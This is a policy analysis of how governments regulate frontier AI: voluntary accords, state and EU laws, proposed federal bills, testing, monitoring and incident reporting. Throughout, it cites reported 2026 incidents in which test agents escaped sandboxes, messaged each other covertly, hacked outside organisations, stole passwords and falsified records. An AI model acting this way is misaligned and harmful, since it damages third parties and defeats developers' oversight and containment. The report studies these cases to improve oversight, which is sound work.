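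The Accord goes further than most binding law in that it covers training. It specifically asks companies to make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which is what happened in July. But if a company does this badly, nobody outside it can require it to do better.

An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to submit models for government review 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing. The public knows little about how the voluntary review works. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the document that describes it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

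Some officials want more than self-policing. In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the AI task force that Trump announced in October, suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. The task force has 120 days to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its findings are due around the start of February 2027.

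### Self-policing after Three Mile Island

US nuclear power is the best-known case of an industry that policed itself with some success. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO presents the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. According to the political scientist Joseph Rees in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the utilities accepted this because they believed that another serious accident at any one plant could close them all.

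Reactor performance improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. According to the US Energy Information Administration, reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Output is only an indirect sign of safety, although a plant that keeps breaking down produces less. The inspections do not explain all the improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its own rules after the accident, and competition in electricity markets later made idle reactors more expensive.

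Mutual inspection worked partly because a regulator backed it up. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. But both INPO and the regulator missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

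AI developers share some of the utilities' fear, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But most utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they lost little by letting another utility's engineers see their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The Accord's signers have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but not to inspect or grade one another. No federal regulator can shut down a developer that ignores criticism. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence for Kupor's combination of private auditors and public enforcement than for the Accord as it stands.

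### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have made some of these promises compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough measure of its scale. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law requires neither outside audits nor state approval of models.

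New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Before the signing, two of its backers said it would require the largest companies to write safety protocols for severe risks such as help with bioweapons or automated crime (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*). Illinois has since enacted SB 315. Representative Daniel Didech, one of the lawmakers behind it, had also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which would have added third-party audits.

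These laws make it harder for a company to drop a safeguard quietly, because outsiders can compare what it does with what it published. They are weaker when the published plan is poor, since the company can comply fully just by following it.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement among the attempts. None of these is a statute, so the three states' frontier AI laws remain law, but several bills in Congress would replace them.

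### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

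The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 as one way to comply, and most developers follow it, although Meta refused to sign. Developers who sign commit to giving the AI Office a safety report on a model by the time of release, and usually to bringing in independent evaluators. The code also lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider, so European policy recognises emergent risk, at least formally.

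The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It also mostly leaves out models that a company uses only for internal processes. The code partly fills this gap by asking signatories to assess risks throughout development.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All would have to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, and report serious incidents. A company that over the past three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also need a published safety plan and an annual outside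 audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

The verifier would be a private organisation with access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering how likely and how large each is. This standard could be quite permissive. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $10 billion.

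Auditors tend to be lenient with the companies that hire them, and the bill tries to counter this. The Commerce Department would license verifiers only if they were independent of the AI industry. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models that verifier had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this approach, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than lawmakers could rewrite a statute.

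That argument is more convincing for frequent failures than for rare ones. If a lenient verifier approved a model with a 1 in 200 chance of disaster each year, the verifier would still have about a 95 percent chance of keeping a clean record for ten years. A careless developer would have good reason to choose that verifier over a stricter one. The department would have to judge verifiers mainly by the quality of their work, and it would need its own experts to do so.

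If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would need a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with up to $1 million for most other breaches, and wilful violations would be crimes. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

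Industry critics object to the cost and intrusiveness. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in the draft that preceded the bill. In return, the Act would give the industry a single national rule by stopping states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk.

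The bill has not become law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections then changed the negotiations. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but had not released the full text by November 29 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

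Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Ending debate usually takes 60 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes 67, so a new law will need some Republican support.

### Approval before release

Some senators would go further and let the government keep a model off the market. In September John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe,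 and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also gain the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, and Cruz emphasised biological and nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would do little about accidents among AI agents. The senators had not published any text by mid-September, and by late November Cruz hoped for an agreement in the next Congress, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports.

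Bills that require testing outright have done no better. Cruz blocked one that would have required 45 days of government access to a model before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require Department of Energy testing for models above a set amount of computing power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several more proposals for the next Congress. One from Senator Mark Warner would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

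China already reviews AI services before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. The official standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 of them must be acceptable. Regulators also question the model themselves, and can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

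The Chinese system shows that a government can review chatbots before release without stopping the industry from growing. It provides less evidence about whether review can prevent accidents, because most of the risks in the standard concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and false information, and the test consists of one model answering questions. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China.

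### Would licensing be constitutional?

A US law that required permission to release a model would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make a mathematician obtain an export licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new ruling. But in 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer could argue that a model is code and that its answers are speech.

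Courts have been more willing to accept rules aimed at what code does than rules aimed at what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban concerned its function. By this reasoning, the government has a fairly strong legal case for restricting an agent because it breaks into computers, and a weaker one for blocking a model because of the ideas or information in its answers.

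*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, also set procedural requirements for advance review: the censor had to justify a ban, any delay had to be brief and a court had to decide promptly. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this pattern, since its orders expire and the secretary has to defend them. However, the developer would have to ask for a hearing, whereas *Freedman* required the censor to go to court. A law that made every model wait for approval with no deadline would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than one that let the secretary suspend a particular model on stated evidence.

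Using licensed verifiers is also open to legal challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) that Congress may not give private companies the power to regulate their competitors. Courts have since accepted private bodies that work under an agency's supervision. The bill's verifiers would probably qualify, because the Commerce Department would license them and only the secretary could suspend a model. Laws that only require companies to publish information also carry some legal risk. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish safety plans should be easier to defend, because the plans are more factual than those reports.

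### Who would do the testing?

All the stronger proposals depend on people who can test a frontier model and recognise a bad answer from its developer. The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, building on a task force that had received an initial £100 million. The institute is the best-known public tester, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on developers to grant it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form, and a later secretary could abolish it because no statute establishes it. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have written it into law.

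Government testers can also cause accidents, as the UK institute did when agents exceeded their instructions in its tests. If a law sent many more models to a government laboratory, the laboratory would need containment at least as good as the developers'. Private testing has a similar weakness, since Anthropic and Meta both had incidents in tests involving the contractor Irregular. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the market for verifiers and on how independent the verifiers are from the AI industry.

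Testers also need methods that do not exist yet, and companies have little reason to pay for research that helps their competitors equally. Some governments fund this research. In 2025 the UK institute announced the Alignment Project, with about £15 million from public and private partners for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Such sums are tiny compared with what developers spend on making models more capable. The institute has also published its testing software for anyone to use. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports compulsory audits, warns that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If Purser is right, a testing budget that stays level will provide less assurance each year.

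### Why a model can pass and still cause an accident

Nearly all of these measures assess one developer's model at a time, so they would miss behaviour that appears only when agents interact, such as the July agents acting on one another's messages.

Timing is an equally serious problem. China's review, the Senate proposals and the bills on testing before release would not have applied in July, because OpenAI was not releasing the research model. The EU Act exempts most testing before release from its rules. California's law would at most have produced a summary of risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would have applied to the model during development, because it covers companies once they start training and lets a verifier see records at any time.

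Its definitions fit emergent accidents less well. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Emergent accidents are hard to foresee almost by definition. The July attack injured nobody and, as far as anyone knows, did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control, but the secretary could have suspended the model only by arguing that something far worse was about to happen.

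The bill also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model "materially contributed". This is reasonable where a model played a trivial part, but it works less well if agents from ten companies bring down a payment system together, because each developer could say that its own model contributed little. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has a similar gap, since it applies to each model regardless of how many copies run together. A thousand agents built on a model just below the threshold would fall outside the Act.

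Even access to the records would not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages and let the testing continue. An outside verifier would have helped only if it had understood the messages better than the staff did or been more willing to stop the test.

### Testing groups, arguing for safety and checking during training

On September 16 a coalition of advocacy groups cited the summer's multi-agent incidents in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). The coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. This would solve part of the timing problem, but the letter includes no method for testing a group of agents.

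A group test would run many agents together and look for behaviour that none of them shows alone. The July attack suggests that the test should include impossible tasks, shared software and a few agents told to recruit the others.

Group tests require a lot of computing. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 percent of runs, a tester needs 299 runs in a row without one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. With a thousand agents in each group, that means 299,000 agent runs, and the result holds only for the conditions tested. The July attack began in a test, so testers would also first have to show that the agents could not escape the test environment. Even so, testing groups of moderate size should catch behaviour that appears readily, as message-sharing did at OpenAI. Omitting such tests would be hard to defend for agents that a company plans to run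 by the thousand.

Regulators in other industries require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer makes the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case suits emergent risk better than a fixed list of tests because the developer has to describe the whole arrangement in which the model will be used, not only the model.

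*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI. The developer defines the system and its setting, names unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. The developer then divides the system into parts, assesses each part, and finally assesses the risk from the parts acting together. An honest safety case for the July test would have included the claim that agents could not communicate. Evidence against that claim was available from May, and a rule that testing stops when a central claim fails would have given the staff on call a clear reason to stop.

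Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case did so incompetently, assuming from the start that its long service record meant it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same error in AI companies. The value of a safety case therefore depends on whether the reviewer is willing to reject it.

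Checks during training would catch problems earlier still. A law could require an assessment each time training passes a set amount of computing power, or before a company first runs a new model as an agent on its own network. But checks at fixed intervals may be too infrequent. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet within 18 days of a first attempted break-in. An inspector who came every three months, the usual interval for California's summaries, could have missed everything that happened in between.

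Continuous monitoring is more useful than a visit for fast-moving behaviour. OpenAI had monitoring software in July but was not running it on those tests. A rule could require developers to monitor every agent with network access, and require an outside auditor to check that the monitor is on and that someone responds to its alerts. Such a rule would have applied to the July tests, and it would cost less than most of the reviews before Congress.

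## How does a government find out what went wrong?

Monitoring software alerts the developer that runs it, not the government. A government can require companies to report serious incidents quickly, so that officials can limit the damage and warn others. It can also collect reports of near misses, which happen more often than disasters and may expose the same weaknesses. Finding the causes takes a separate investigation, which can last months and requires access to models, records and staff. Lawmakers have so far focused on reports of serious incidents, and their rules had little effect in July 2026.

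### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

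At a hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency office said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be narrower, because it applies to deception in a test designed to provoke deception, and ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking. The agents' falsified records might therefore have counted if the state had considered them dangerous enough.

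New York's RAISE Act will give companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, write that the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A company that is slow to decide would therefore get more time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring the law closer to California's and put the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of enforcing it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

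The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's generative AI rules require companies to report illegal content but don't specify a deadline in hours. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident above a set severity.

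| Jurisdiction | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from loss of control or a stolen model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York | Critical safety incidents, along similar lines to California | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
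| EU | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| China | Illegal content from generative AI; cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | No fixed time for content; usually 4 hours for cybersecurity incidents | In force |

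The public can see very little of what companies have reported. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year, but the first is not due until January 1, 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If January's summary lists no incidents, that will not settle the question, because the law defines a reportable incident so narrowly that a company could have had several alarming incidents without having to report any.

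OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI later filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the AI Office knew of another incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, but had received no formal report of it from OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the AI Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

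It is also unclear how far the duty covers accidents in testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the July attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One of the models in that attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. An accident involving only unreleased models would be harder to bring under the Act, which mostly exempts development before release. How to treat models that escape from tests is an open question in the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

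### Applying the deadlines to July

If all these rules had applied to the Hugging Face attack, the deadlines would have run from July 20, when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. China's four hours would have ended that day or early the next, New York's 72 hours on July 23, the EU code's five days on July 25 and California's 15 days on August 4. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21, so it met every deadline except perhaps China's, though no American law required it to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that the United States needs better rules on sharing information.

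The intrusion ended on July 13, but OpenAI noticed nothing until its first alert on July 19. Cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to one would bring the report forward by two weeks, but it would not shorten that six-day delay, because the deadline runs from discovery.

Governments could learn what went wrong sooner by requiring developers to monitor their models. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself has asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information.

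Victims' reports could help too, and California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face knew on July 13 that it was under attack, a week before OpenAI understood why. If Hugging Face had reported the attack to an agency that day, and the agency had asked the few companies able to run such agents to search their records, OpenAI might have found the stolen passwords several days earlier. This method fails when victims don't notice the attack, as with at least two of the organisations Anthropic's model broke into.

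A broader definition of an incident would have made more difference than a shorter deadline. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board on June 27, but unauthorised messages between agents are not a serious incident under any of these rules. If they were, OpenAI would have had to report the discovery by June 30 in New York and by July 2 under the EU code, before the agents escaped again on July 8. California's deadline would have been July 12, during the intrusion.

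### Reporting a broken assumption

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a rule that would come much closer to covering the message board. Before releasing a frontier model, developers would have to write a safety case covering only threats to national security, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Any event that weakens a claim in the safety case would then count as an incident.

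Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help someone without security training to intercept and alter the data traffic of critical infrastructure. If the company then finds that the model gave such a user this help against an electricity substation, the claim is false and the company must report the event, whether or not the power went out.

Ortega prefers this to a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An on-call engineer might not know enough about water treatment plants to judge what is plausible, but can compare an event with a written claim. Nuclear regulators also use concrete triggers. In 2024 a US utility had to report that a plant's secondary containment, which helps to keep radiation in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested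 a meltdown was coming.

After these preparations, which form the first phase of the regime, the second phase would require the developer to notify a government agency as soon as it discovers an incident, and within 24 hours at most. The first report could be short, covering what happened, the effects and the developer's response. The agency would coordinate any emergency action, for example by helping grid companies restore power. Ortega takes the deadline from other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories must report escaped organisms to the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours.

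In the third phase, the agency would investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model and some access to its internal workings. It could then require all relevant developers, not only the one that had the accident, to improve their safeguards.

The definition suits emergent risk because staff only have to notice that a claim has failed, without predicting what the failure will lead to. However, Ortega applies the regime only to publicly released models and just notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use, so the regime as proposed would have missed the June warning.

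The regime also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because a company that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case beforehand and require broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broader claims require engineers to use more judgement in deciding whether an event weakens them, which makes the rule more like the OECD definition. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring some narrow claims, for example that agents in a test cannot reach the internet or one another. Ortega does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim.

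### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early on the way to Washington's Dulles airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme for reporting near misses the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection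 does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and sends alerts about urgent hazards.

Flying has become far safer since then. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Near-miss reporting can account for only part of this roughly 39-fold improvement, because engines, navigation, collision warnings and training also improved. NASA cautions that voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

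More direct evidence comes from a study of US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007 (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016). Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. OpenAI's message board in May was a near miss of this less obvious kind, since at first it held little more than notes about missing files. Collecting reports of such problems would therefore achieve little unless someone had the job of asking how the problems might combine with other faults.

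An AI programme would also need a different kind of protection, because pilots mainly fear the regulator, while engineers at AI companies have more reason to fear their employers. Engineers could report to an outside body without their managers' approval, which would help with the problem Barkett and colleagues describe, in which safety teams' warnings never reach management. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes, but whistleblowing usually means accusing somebody, which most near-miss reports don't do. People may file near-miss reports more readily if doing so is routine.

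### Who investigates?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA, leads investigations of major air accidents. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975. It can demand evidence, but it cannot write rules or punish anyone, and courts may not use its findings on probable cause in lawsuits for damages. It makes recommendations, and recipients have adopted about four-fifths of them. Independence matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. A government institute that had approved or tested an AI model could likewise have contributed to an accident involving that model.

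Governments do not always act on good information. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the design. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash killed 157 people less than five months after the first.

The United States briefly had something similar for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. The board's report on how Chinese hackers had entered Microsoft's email systems blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members came from industry and had possible conflicts of interest. The department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025. A board for AI accidents would be better protected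 from such a dismissal if Congress created it by statute.

No such board exists, so investigations have depended on what companies permit. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure in July, METR called for independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR wants them to establish. Investigators would first examine the misbehaviour, including which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause in training, for example by checking whether specific training runs had rewarded the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause.

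METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

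The investigation that METR staff joined in August fell well short of this. According to Wijk and colleagues, it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators could not question the unreleased model that did most of the work.

Investigators with access to the models could rerun an AI accident with one thing changed, which air crash investigators cannot do with a crash. They could give one group of agents a shared message board and deny it to another, or replace the impossible tasks with possible ones. If only the groups with both a board and impossible tasks attacked outsiders, that would be strong evidence of an emergent cause. A replay that caused no harm would be weaker evidence than one that did, because a model might behave differently if it recognised the replay, and a rare combination might not recur. Ablation tests are harder because retraining a frontier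 model is very expensive, although investigators could try them first on smaller models.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to having the legal power to investigate what went wrong, because it can obtain access to models, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. But it can also impose fines, so companies have reason to be guarded with its investigators. A separate body with the same access but no power to fine might get franker answers.

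### Secrets, lawsuits and trivial reports

Developers worry that reports will expose trade secrets. California addresses this with a confidential channel through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts reports from public records requests. Officials must also consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. But other developers cannot guard against a failure they never hear about. Removing names from shared reports gives only partial protection, because so few companies build frontier models that a detailed description may identify the source. The agency could instead publish the technical lesson, such as that agents can use a shared software service to post messages to each other, and leave out how the company trains its models.

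The legal risk of disclosing an incident is harder to deal with. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, California's attorney general sued it for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The state has good reason to pursue a company whose carelessness harmed others, but rivals may decide to disclose less.

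Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of coming out anyway. Without a penalty, hiding the incident would cost only $10 million on average. To make hiding as costly as reporting, the government would need a fine of $200 million, because a 20 percent chance of losing $250 million comes to $50 million on average. A fine that size is 200 times California's maximum, but the EU could impose it on a company with a turnover of about $7 billion.

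Governments can also reduce the legal risk of reporting an incident. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although this does not stop others from suing over the facts. Aviation regulators go further by waiving penalties for near misses, while accidents can still be punished. The same approach would suit AI, because it encourages early warnings without excusing a company that has harmed someone.

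The remaining objection is that trivial reports would overwhelm officials. Georgetown's CSET recommended limiting mandatory reports to actual harms and near misses above a set level of severity, which would exclude minor failures such as an AI system jamming a printer. The concern is reasonable. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after its July incidents. If one in 100,000 had contained something reportable, the agency would have received 4,810 reports from that search alone. Reviewing them at four hours each would occupy ten or eleven full-time analysts for a year.

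But a threshold based on severity would also have excluded the early notes on OpenAI's message board. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends choosing thresholds to fit a policy's purpose. Severity is a sensible test for emergency reports, where officials may have to act within hours. For near misses, a short list of reportable events would work better, such as an agent leaving its test environment, falsifying a log or opening an unapproved channel to other agents. Companies could report these on brief standard forms, or send monthly totals for the most common ones. The agency could ask for full records when the same event appeared at several companies or became more frequent.

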